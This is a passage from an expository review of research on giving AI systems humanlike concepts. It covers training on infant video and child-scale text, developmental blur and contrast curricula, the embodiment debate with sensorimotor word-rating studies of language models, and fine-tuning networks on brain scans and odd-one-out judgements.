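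Networks trained on infant recordings can do well on other tests. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted ten tasks from a set of tests for young children, covering spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. A small network trained from scratch on such recordings beat GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, on some of the tasks. This is evidence of efficient learning, but a high score doesn't show that the network solves the tasks as a child would.

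### Learning from the pictures alone

A child can learn to tell dogs from birds before knowing either word. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on unlabelled video, without speech, from each of three children. They then tested how useful the networks' representations were for recognising objects and places and for outlining objects. A network trained on 194 hours of video from one child averaged about 70 per cent of the performance of the same network trained on ImageNet, compared with 19 per cent for an untrained network.

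The child's viewpoint didn't give the network any clear advantage. A network trained on two hundred hours of short YouTube clips scored 75 per cent, and one trained on the same amount of video from adults' head cameras scored 66 per cent. The child-trained network grouped dogs, birds, vehicles and food without labels, but it was more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet-trained network. That sensitivity doesn't make it more humanlike, since people recognise a cup on any table. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so the cause may be a lack of varied backgrounds rather than the child's viewpoint.

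*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examines the internal features of a network trained on what an infant saw and heard. The network's simple visual features resembled those of networks trained on ImageNet or web captions, but its deeper layers differed because it had learned a narrower range of high-level concepts. It had still learned some visual concepts that its training text had no word for.

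The most successful use of infant video so far has been in teaching models physical understanding. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a vision transformer on 868 hours of BabyView. The network receives one frame and a random tenth of a second frame from less than half a second later, then predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what things look like, so the visible patches of the second mainly show how those things have moved.

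The researchers can then test the network without giving it any labelled examples. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup in the input and see which other parts of the predicted picture move. The network was also over 90 per cent accurate at picking the farther of two points, and it scored close to 100 per cent on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts objects. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

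The prediction task made much of the difference, since the same network did substantially worse when both frames were equally hidden. This supports part of the design answer, because a learner gets more from the same childlike video when it has a suitable task and way of using what it has learned. But the network is a transformer, so the result doesn't favour copying the layout of the cortex.

Training on infant video did not make the network more brain-like either. Its match with human and macaque brain activity in higher visual areas was 1.5 to 2.1 per cent lower than when it learned from its standard video collection, depending on network size. For V-JEPA2, another video network, the drop was 10.4 per cent. Aw and colleagues show that a network can learn about physical events from little data, but they do not show how it would acquire named concepts such as "toy" or "lunch".

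### A childlike amount of text

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The amount of text is closer to what a child hears than the content is. In 2025, speech recorded around children made up 29 million words of the standard 100 million, and most of the rest came from children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Models could also go through the text ten times.

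*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries in the 2025 round tended to come from new architectures and training objectives. One winner was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word. Another learned partly from a larger model's feedback. The larger model was trained on far more text than any child encounters, so this approach is less childlike than the word limit suggests.

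The organisers also added tests of how humanlike the models are. One uses surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave a word before seeing it. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. The model scores well if people take longer to read the words with high surprisal. Other tests check whether models learn words in the same order as children, and whether they form the past tense of invented verbs as people do, for example by turning "veed" into "veeded" or "ved".

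These tests measure humanlike language processing. But the competition limits all the models to the same amount of text, so its rankings can't show whether training on about as much language as a child encounters makes a model more humanlike. To find out, researchers need to compare the same model after different amounts of training. They can now do this because entrants have to submit versions saved at intervals during training, starting at 1 million words.

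Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models could predict people's brain responses even after training on about as much language as a child might realistically encounter. This kind of match with the brain therefore doesn't require enormous amounts of text, though that doesn't mean less text gives a better match. The result also needs the checks for word position and word rate that Hadidi and colleagues applied to earlier brain scores.

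The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) trained small models on either speech to children or Wikipedia, in English and French. Training on the speech improved grammar judgements more in models trained on one language, while training on Wikipedia gave better results on tests of meaning. The pattern held across three architectures. If it holds more widely, making the text more like what children hear could leave a model with poorer concepts.

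Adding pictures hasn't solved this. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' own models, and Charpentier and colleagues report that image-and-text models were still difficult to train a year later.

### Blurred pictures first

A newborn's view of the world is blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless. Head-camera video doesn't capture this, because the camera's image quality doesn't depend on the child's age. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of sight by altering ordinary training photographs. They used decades of measurements of human vision to set the blur, contrast and colour for each age, with the full course of training representing the first 25 years of life.

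Colour is the simplest of the three. The network sees a mixture of a grey and a coloured version of each picture:

picture = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour

S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. For contrast, the procedure splits each picture into wave-like patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

threshold = P β (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the picture's strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, t is age in months, and β and λ are constants. If P is 1,000,000, β is 0.0001 and λ is 100, the threshold is 100 at birth, when C is 0. At 200 months, if C has reached 0.9, the threshold is 5. A pattern with a power of 50 is therefore invisible to the network at birth but visible at 200 months.

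The main test used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias measures how strongly an observer favours shape over texture, from 0 to 1. It is about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds. An ordinary convolutional network scored 0.34 and recognised normal objects with 63.0 per cent accuracy. With settings that favoured accuracy, the developmental training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a version that favoured shape reached 0.90.

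Lu and colleagues then tested what had caused the change. Shape bias was lower when they presented the same range of alterations in random order, so the order mattered. Contrast had the largest effect. Developing contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while developing only visual sharpness raised it to 0.41. The balanced training also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers.

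The networks also improved on other tests. One test hides large abstract shapes in the layout of a scene. A network trained to favour shape found 36 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for the ordinary network and 15 per cent for GPT-4o. This test is important because networks trained on pictures with altered textures can also have a high shape bias, but one of them found only 14 per cent of the shapes. With severe noise, blur or bad weather, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. Under one strong adversarial attack, which makes small changes designed to fool a network, its accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary network.

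This is the clearest evidence that childlike training makes recognition more humanlike. It mostly concerns how a network assigns objects to categories such as "aeroplane", because people supplied the categories as labels in the main experiments. Networks that learned without labels had a similar gain in shape bias, but nobody has shown that such training changes how a network organises more abstract concepts.

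### Easy material first

Other attempts to copy the order of a child's experiences have had much less effect. Aw and colleagues trained their network in a single pass through one child's video, in order of age, shuffling clips only within periods of up to a day. It performed about as well as when it was trained on the same video in random order.

The usual method for language is a curriculum, which sorts text from easy to hard. It was the most popular approach in the 2025 BabyLM round, but the most successful entries relied on other changes. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained models with half a billion weights on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), sorted by six measures of difficulty. Most of the orderings sped up early learning, but by the end the models were no better or only slightly better than one trained in random order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026)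 reports that models pass through the same broad phases of learning in any of four orders, and that sorting helps small models most.

*Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) is the one partial exception. A model predicted language better when it trained first on text that people had labelled as simple, but starting with everyday text made learning worse. A curriculum that matched difficulty to the model's growing competence was no better than random order.

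The vision and text results may differ because sorting text leaves every sentence intact, whereas Lu and colleagues removed from images the fine texture that networks tend to rely on. The studies also measured different things. The balanced visual training more than doubled shape bias but lowered accuracy, so it would have looked like a failure on accuracy alone. Text curricula could similarly change what a model relies on without much effect on its overall score.

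### No tests of values

None of these studies measured values, either represented or held. The video studies tested words, objects and physical events, and the 2025 BabyLM tests covered grammar, general knowledge, reasoning and similarity to human language processing. For its 2026 round, BabyLM removed toxic language from the training text. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original text and another on the cleaned text, then test how well each predicts what people would find cruel or unfair. This would show whether the toxic language affects represented values, but testing held values would require a system that acts on its own preferences.

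## Giving a system senses and a body

Infants learn words from their everyday experience, but a network learns very little from head-camera recordings of that experience. One possible reason is that infants have bodies. A body supplies sensory data, such as the weight of a saucepan. It also lets a learner control which data it gets, since a child who wonders how heavy the pan is can lift it. Finally, a body has internal needs. These mainly affect what a learner wants, while sensory data and control could change its concepts.

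### Is bodily simulation necessary?

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. Its best-known claim about language is that people understand words by simulating what the words describe, with the same brain tissue they use to perceive and move. On this account, understanding "kick" partly reactivates the circuits that move the leg.

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott separates two forms of this claim. The strong form is that people cannot understand language without simulation. The weak form is only that simulation happens, perhaps as a by-product that understanding doesn't require.

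There is good evidence that simulation happens. In one kind of experiment, people read "He hammered the nail into the wall", then see a picture of a nail and say whether the sentence mentioned it. They tend to answer faster when the pictured nail is horizontal, or vertical if the sentence says "floor" instead. The sentence never gives the nail's direction, so readers must have worked it out. But this result fits both forms. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) point out in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* that a reader might first infer "horizontal nail" without any imagery, and the image might follow without contributing anything.

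To test the strong form, researchers have to interfere with the simulation and see whether understanding suffers. Trott describes a 2005 study that applied magnetic pulses to the brain areas that control the arms or the legs. Pulses to the arm area made people recognise arm words such as "pick" faster than leg words such as "kick", and pulses to the leg area had the opposite effect. In another study, people who tapped their feet had more trouble remembering leg words, and people who tapped their hands had more trouble with arm words. The motor system therefore seems to contribute something, but these tasks measured recognition speed or memory for words, and someone can be a little slower to recognise "kick" and still know exactly what it means.

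If the strong form is true and applies to machines too, a system that only reads text lacks something essential, and its concepts should differ most from human ones for words about sensing and moving. If only the weak form is true, such a system could have humanlike concepts, as long as text contains the necessary information. A gap between text-trained systems and people would therefore not prove the strong form, because text may leave out some of that information.

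### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in the most detail in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared human ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500.

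The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six asked how strongly people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five asked how much they experience it by moving the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. But the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much "human beings" do. The test therefore measures what a model can report about human experience, and a model could in principle do well without having any experience itself.

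People disagree with one another too, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual raters and checked whether they were as similar as pairs of people were. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that a model was less similar to a person than people were to one another.

| Model | General dimensions | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
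| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Differences in sample size don't explain this pattern. The standard for the general dimensions used 22,730 pairs of people, compared with 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement. Smaller samples make it harder to detect that a model falls short, so there should have been more apparent matches for senses and movement, but there were fewer. The pattern also remained after the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

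Representational similarity analysis gave slightly different results. The two OpenAI models matched people only a little less well on the senses than on the general dimensions (by 0.13 standard deviations), but far less well on movement (by 1.87). The two Google models matched people far less well on both the senses and movement, with about the same drop for each.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may write about movements less often than about sights and sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation supports strong embodiment, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

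### Whether pictures close the gap

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. If pictures help, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 most on dimensions that have a lot to do with vision. Xu and colleagues measured each dimension's link with vision by how closely people's ratings on it followed their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. They then calculated the improvement on each dimension:

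improvement = z(r with pictures) − z(r without), where z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Here r is the correlation between a model's ratings and the average human ratings. The function z stretches the scale near 1, where gains are harder to make. On concreteness, which is strongly linked to vision, r rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4, an improvement of 1.66 − 0.89 = 0.77. On pleasantness, it rose from 0.90 to 0.93, an improvement of only 0.19. Across all 18 dimensions, the strength of the link with vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26 per cent for the Google models.

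The models in each pair differ in more than their training on pictures, so the apparent effect of pictures may have another cause. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about ten times the size of GPT-3.5, and the two companies have published little about how they trained any of these models. A larger model may also learn more visual knowledge from text. GPT-3.5 was already close to people on pleasantness, so GPT-4 had more room to improve on the visual dimensions, whatever caused the improvement.

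*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) sought a fairer comparison, between GPT-4o and GPT-4. GPT-4o takes sound and video as well as text and pictures and, judging by its price, is probably no larger than GPT-4. It matched people less well than GPT-4 did, though it should have done better if more kinds of input made concepts more humanlike. Its ratings fell within the normal range of human disagreement for 74 per cent of 3,611 words, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-4. For sight, its ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with people's, while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.69, about the same as between two groups of people.

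The best comparisons pair a text model with a version of it that developers also trained on pictures. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four such pairs on 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. One question is whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Training on pictures raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The largest text model scored 62.3 per cent and its picture-trained version scored 63.9 per cent, while people scored 86 per cent.

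The models did surprisingly well on questions about senses they lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored 92 per cent on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, slightly above the human score of 88 per cent. But it scored only 60 per cent on the visual questions, where people scored 85 per cent. The hardest visual questions asked about shapes that had been folded, cut or turned, or about the positions of body parts. A proponent of embodiment could argue that people need simulation to answer these questions. Yet training on similar questions, without any body, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 58 to 79 per cent, though it did not significantly improve a different family of models.

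Even when models learn from pictures, they pick up only some of what people infer from a sentence. Jones and colleagues gave four image-trained networks a version of the nail test, checking whether they represented a sentence as closer to the matching picture than to the mismatching one. All four matched an eagle in the sky to outstretched wings and an eagle in its nest to folded wings. Two also matched coffee without milk to a picture of darker coffee. None showed a reliable effect for an object's orientation or apparent size. This may be because captions often accompany pictures of objects in typical shapes and colours, but seldom depend on which way up an object is.

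### How newer models score

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including several released in 2026, on a similar rating task covering 751 nouns and 14 dimensions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the model was either somewhat below the human level or almost at it.

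The newer models have largely caught up on the sensory dimensions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on these, but only 0.19 on movement. Sensory scores rose consistently with model size, but movement scores didn't. In one family, increasing model size from 4 billion to 27 billion weights raised the sensory score from −0.09 to 0.70, but the movement score only from 0.49 to 0.61. However, the movement score comes from a single question about self-motion, so it is weaker evidence than the five movement dimensions that Xu and colleagues used.

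Training on pictures doesn't seem to explain the progress on the senses. Qwen 3 8B, a text model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen 3-VL 8B, a model of the same size that was also trained on pictures, scored 0.30. This shows that a fairly small model can do well without pictures, but not that pictures do harm, because the two models' training also differs in other ways.

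A second task produced a much larger gap between the models and people. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for the first four properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into sensory experiences, feelings and other internal states, social situations, and word associations, then compared how often the models and people gave each kind of answer for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

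Part of this gap might come from language, since the human answers were in German and the models worked in English. But a second experiment with different words and categories also found correlations of at most about 0.36, against a ceiling of 0.91. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have learned which words people connect with feelings or sensations, but don't mention these connections as people do unless asked. Training as an assistant may also have changed what the models mention unprompted, in which case the gap would reflect their habits more than their concepts.

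A model doesn't need a body to rate words more like people do, either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of how strongly people sense things and act on them. On 1,572 evaluation words, the similarity between its ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. But training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format barely improved the ratings, so some of the gain may have come from learning how people use a rating scale.

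The dimensions closest to values matter most for the household robot, and lacking a body seems to affect these least. In Chlapanis and colleagues' rating task, every model, regardless of size, scored between 0.58 and 0.84 on both the social dimension and the group that includes emotion and morality. A robot that learned from text could probably tell that people find humiliation unpleasant. But the listing task suggests that the robot might not take the owner's feelings into account when nobody has mentioned them.

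### People who lack one kind of experience

A text-trained model differs from a person in its architecture, its learning rule and almost all its input, so we can't attribute its failures to the missing senses alone. People born blind are a better comparison because they have a human brain, body and drives but lack one kind of input.

If understanding "red" required simulating the experience of seeing red, people born blind should lack part of its meaning. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott reviews studies going back to the 1980s in which blind people judged how similar colours are. Their judgements were often close to those of sighted people, though they varied more from person to person.

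A 2021 study by Judy Kim and her colleagues tested two kinds of colour knowledge in blind and sighted people. Blind people agreed with one another less than sighted people did when asked for a common colour of various objects. But the two groups did equally well when asked how likely two objects of the same kind are to have the same colour. Both knew that two strawberries or two fire engines probably match, and that two pairs of trousers may not. Almost all the sighted people explained that a polar bear's white fur hides it in the snow, while some blind people said polar bears were black so that they could absorb heat. These participants had the colour wrong, but their explanation made sense and they understood that an animal's colour can help it survive.

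Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim's group in which blind people had significant difficulty sorting animals by colour. Language and reasoning seem able to supply the structure of a concept while still leaving gaps in the particular facts that sighted people learn by looking.

People born without arms allow a similar test for movement, because they have seen others reach and grasp but have never done so with their own hands. In 2016 the psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born without arms, or with very short ones, could recognise, anticipate and remember other people's arm movements about as well as anyone else, though individuals varied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must simulate a movement to understand it. But the experiments mainly concerned movements that people watched, and someone without arms may grasp things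 with their feet.

These cases count against the strong form, but they don't show that text is enough for a machine. A blind person can still feel the shape of a strawberry, taste it and hear others talk about it while they eat. Kim and her colleagues also argue that people use causal reasoning to turn what they hear into knowledge, which text-analysis programs of the time did not do. The cases do show that a humanlike concept can survive the loss of one kind of input when the rest of the person is typical. This gives builders a reason to be cautious about claims that any single sense is indispensable.

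### What control over the data adds

*Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) compares the way robots learn with a classic experiment on kittens. In each pair, one kitten walked around, and its movements carried the other through the same surroundings, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked could guide their paws by sight and avoided an apparent drop, but the passengers could not do so reliably. The difference came from control over their own movement. However, the tests measured skill in moving, and nobody knows how the kittens grouped objects.

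Controlling a body could affect a system's concepts by helping it separate causes from coincidences. Suppose a network watches videos in which people lift full pans with two hands and empty ones with one. It can't easily tell whether they use two hands because of the weight, the heat or the risk of spilling. A robot can test the effect of weight without heat by filling a pan with cold sand and trying to lift it with one hand.

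Control also lets a learner choose the most informative test. Suppose a robot has 1,024 objects in order of weight and has to find the heaviest one it can lift. If it always tries the middle of the remaining range, it needs ten attempts, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A robot that watches lifts of randomly chosen objects can be certain only once it has seen both the heaviest object it can lift and the next one up, which takes 1,024/2 + 1,024 = 1,536 lifts on average. In cases like this, control makes learning faster without changing what the robot learns, so a company with enough recordings could do without it.

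Most robots currently learn more like the carried kitten. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* explains that developers typically collect robot data by having a person steer the machine remotely, so the person decides what the robot sees. Such recordings can include the commands that moved the arm, which the carried kitten never received. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a simulated agent instead chooses the movements that should most improve its model of what it sees. It learns how its movements change the view before it meets objects it can act on, so it can then tell the effects of its own motion from those of touching something.

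### Concepts in systems trained to act

Recent work on robots mostly measures how well they perform, which is only indirect evidence about their concepts. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google agent that follows instructions to play video games. Google's ordinary Gemini models, which had learned from text and pictures, did badly in the same virtual worlds until the researchers trained them on gameplay. Acting competently is therefore a separate ability that learning from text and pictures doesn't provide. But lacking that ability doesn't imply having different concepts, since a person who has never played a game can have the same concept of a ladder as an expert player.

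*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) studies a concept more directly. A model that learned to count with movement was more accurate than models that only looked, at every amount of training data. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs helped the moving model but lowered the accuracy of the others by about 15 percentage points. In a plot of the moving model's internal activity, the numbers lay in order along a line, from small to large. This is a plausible case of a body changing a representation. But counting is also an action, which people learn partly by pointing at one thing after another, so it may benefit from movement more than most concepts do.

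Other evidence suggests that acting and reading lead to similar concepts. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" on a small grid. The agent's representations of words started out identical, so anything it learned about them came from linking instructions to actions. For each of the 108 possible instructions, the researchers found the 15 that the agent treated as most similar. About 70 per cent of these were also among the 15 most similar for three large language models, compared with 13 per cent for random representations.

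A rough match in how the two systems group the instructions could explain most of this agreement. The 108 instructions combine six verbs, three objects and six colours, so each shares its verb with 17 others. If two systems grouped the instructions by verb but were otherwise unrelated, they would share on average 15/17 ≈ 88 per cent of the 15 nearest neighbours, but only 1/17 ≈ 6 per cent of the single nearest ones. Milano and Nolfi found about 70 and 5 per cent. Vision networks and language models similarly agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions. The agent also learned by imitating a program that already knew what to do, so it had no control over its data, and the researchers compared it with other models rather than with people.

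Commercial robots make the question harder to study. Developers usually start with a model already trained on web pictures and text, then train it to control a robot. According to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), such models inherit the links between words and pictures, but their representations of action come from training that rewards accurate positions in space. Human verbs group actions differently. People use different verbs for putting a cup down and dropping it, even though the arm movements may differ by only a few centimetres. Moving a cup to the left of a plate may differ far more from moving it to the right, but people use the same verb for both. More robot training could therefore make a system's movements more precise without making its concepts of action more humanlike.

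A direct test would need at least three copies of one network. The first would choose its own actions, the second would learn from the first one's recordings, and the third would get only the pictures from those recordings. Researchers could compare all three with human judgements, using the odd-one-out task or the movement ratings on which language models do worst. A difference between the first two would show what control adds, and a difference between the last two would show what the body's other signals add.

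For values, the ability to interact with people may be more useful than the ability to handle objects. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes ways to combine learning by observation with learning by interaction. For social learning, this would mean watching people, then asking a question or offering help and using their reactions to find out what they want or believe. The paper cites existing systems for motor control, language and complex skills, but reports no known system for social learning.

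## Training a system on brain recordings and human judgements

Changing a system's layout, input or body is an indirect way to make its concepts humanlike, because the builder can only hope that its representations become more humanlike as a result. Researchers can also train the representations themselves to be more like people's and then check whether the system behaves differently. This is the most direct test of whether humanlike representations matter. If a network comes to represent things as people do but behaves exactly as before, a company has little reason to copy the cortex to get the same resemblance.

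### Adding human data to the training

Researchers usually start with a trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They can add a term for human data to the loss, the score that training reduces:

total loss = a × task loss + b × mismatch with people

The numbers a and b set how much the task loss and the mismatch each count towards the total. Suppose a is 1, the task loss is 2.0 and the mismatch is 0.50. A change to the weights would raise the task loss to 2.1 and lower the mismatch to 0.40. If b is 2, the total falls from 3.0 to 2.9, so training would tend to make the change. If b is 0.5, the total rises from 2.25 to 2.30, so training would tend not to make it.

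To calculate the mismatch, researchers need data on how people responded to the same items. Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data*, point out that these datasets are small. One recent speech network learned from over 60,000 hours of sound, while one of the largest sets of scans made with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, covers about 23 hours of video. A network can overfit such a small dataset and lose some of its general skill.

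Any further training changes a network, so a better score afterwards doesn't show that the human data caused the improvement. A good control is a model trained the same way on shuffled data, with each scan or judgement paired with the wrong item. Even if the real data produce better results than the shuffled data, ordinary fine-tuning on the desired behaviour might work just as well, and testing this requires a separate comparison.

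### A sound network and a sitcom

Freteault and colleagues used brain scans of six people who each watched about 36 hours of the sitcom *Friends*. They fine-tuned SoundNet, a small convolutional network trained to identify sounds from internet videos. An encoding model predicted each person's brain activity from SoundNet's response to the soundtrack. Training changed only the encoding model in the baseline version, but in the brain-aligned version it also changed the last four of SoundNet's seven layers to make the predictions more accurate.

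The brain regions that improved most typically gained 0.01 to 0.04 in R², or 15 to 30 per cent of the original value, on a season kept for testing. The researchers then tried the networks on HEAR, a set of 19 unrelated sound tasks such as recognising musical pitch. The brain-aligned versions did significantly better than the original SoundNet on 12 tasks and worse on two. They rose by an average of two places in a ranking with 29 other networks.

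Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Most networks scored about 95 per cent on a task about percussion in Beijing opera, so a slight improvement could move a network past many others. The other large gain in rank was on a task that involved working out where a gunshot came from. Some brain-aligned versions overtook 18 networks on this task, which had only about 100 seconds of training data. SoundNet had also started near the bottom on many tasks, so it had plenty of room to improve.

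Freteault and colleagues report no control that used shuffled scans or trained further on the soundtrack alone. Hours of extra training on speech, laughter and music might have helped regardless of what the network was learning to predict. A network fine-tuned on one person's scans usually predicted that person's brain better than other people's, but networks fine-tuned on five people's scans gained about as many places on HEAR, so whatever helped was not specific to one brain. HEAR measures skill, and a network can get better at locating gunshots without hearing them as people do. Freteault and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether brain-aligned networks judge similarity more as people do.

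### Making language models less brain-like

If brain-like representations help a network, removing them should harm it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested this on three fairly small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with a billion weights. The study used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

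Merlin and Toneva attached a predictor to each model and trained it to predict the brain scans from the model's activity. Normally, backpropagation would also adjust the model to make the scans easier to predict. They inserted a step that reverses the sign of this adjustment, so the model's weights changed to make the scans harder to predict. A second term in the loss kept the model good at predicting words.

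The control models went through the same training with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if both predicted words about equally well and the misaligned one predicted the brain scans significantly worse. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* scans, six of the eight participants had a pair that met these conditions.

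In each of more than 200 datasets, a small classifier was used to predict a property of language from the model's activity, such as whether a verb agreed with its subject. Overall, the misaligned models did significantly worse than the controls, most clearly on grammar and meaning. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of scans. For GPT-2, it was just short of significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055) and inconsistent with the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of the match with the brain.

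These results count how often one model significantly beat the other, however small the margin, so they don't measure how much ability the misaligned models lost. Merlin and Toneva conclude that matching the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But brain scores probably depend largely on the meanings of words. If so, removing whatever predicts the brain also removes information about meaning, which any language system needs. Shuffled scans can't control for this, because they contain nothing useful to remove. A stricter control would remove another signal that is equally easy to predict from the text, and check whether removing the brain signal does more damage.

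Merlin and Toneva also trained models to make the real scans easier to predict. These brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting, but the controls had been trained to make shuffled scans harder to predict. The two groups therefore differed in both the scans and the direction of training, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Compared with the original models, which had no extra training, the brain-tuned models did better in most settings and worse in some.

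### Fine-tuning on odd-one-out judgements

People's choices are another source of human data. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, worked out which properties best explained the odd-one-out choices of people and of several vision networks. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is food, while the networks relied much more on visual properties, such as whether it is round or green.

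*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* describes a method called AligNet that corrects this. The researchers used the 4.7 million human answers in the THINGS collection to fit a linear probe to a large vision network. This raised the network's accuracy from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, against a noise ceiling of 66.7 per cent. The adjusted network then labelled 10 million new triplets of ImageNet pictures with the probability that each pair was the most similar, and other networks learned from these labels.

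If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the student's loss is:

loss = Σ p log(p/q) + λ × (change in the student's weights)²

The sum covers the three pairs in a triplet. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives each pair one third, the sum is about 0.30. It falls to about 0.03 when the student's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second term keeps the student close to its original weights so that it retains what it has already learned.

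The researchers tested the students on new judgements from 473 people. The table shows the range of accuracy across networks and how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of the others. Guessing would again score 33.3 per cent.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before | After | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
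| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A network can score higher than a typical person because the test compares its choices with the majority's, and individuals often differ from the majority. The largest gains were on broad distinctions. Before the training, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented lizards as more similar to other animals.

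The networks' uncertainty also became more humanlike. On the broad triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before the training to about 0.5 afterwards. When an aligned network and an unaligned comparison network chose differently, every participant agreed more often with the aligned one.

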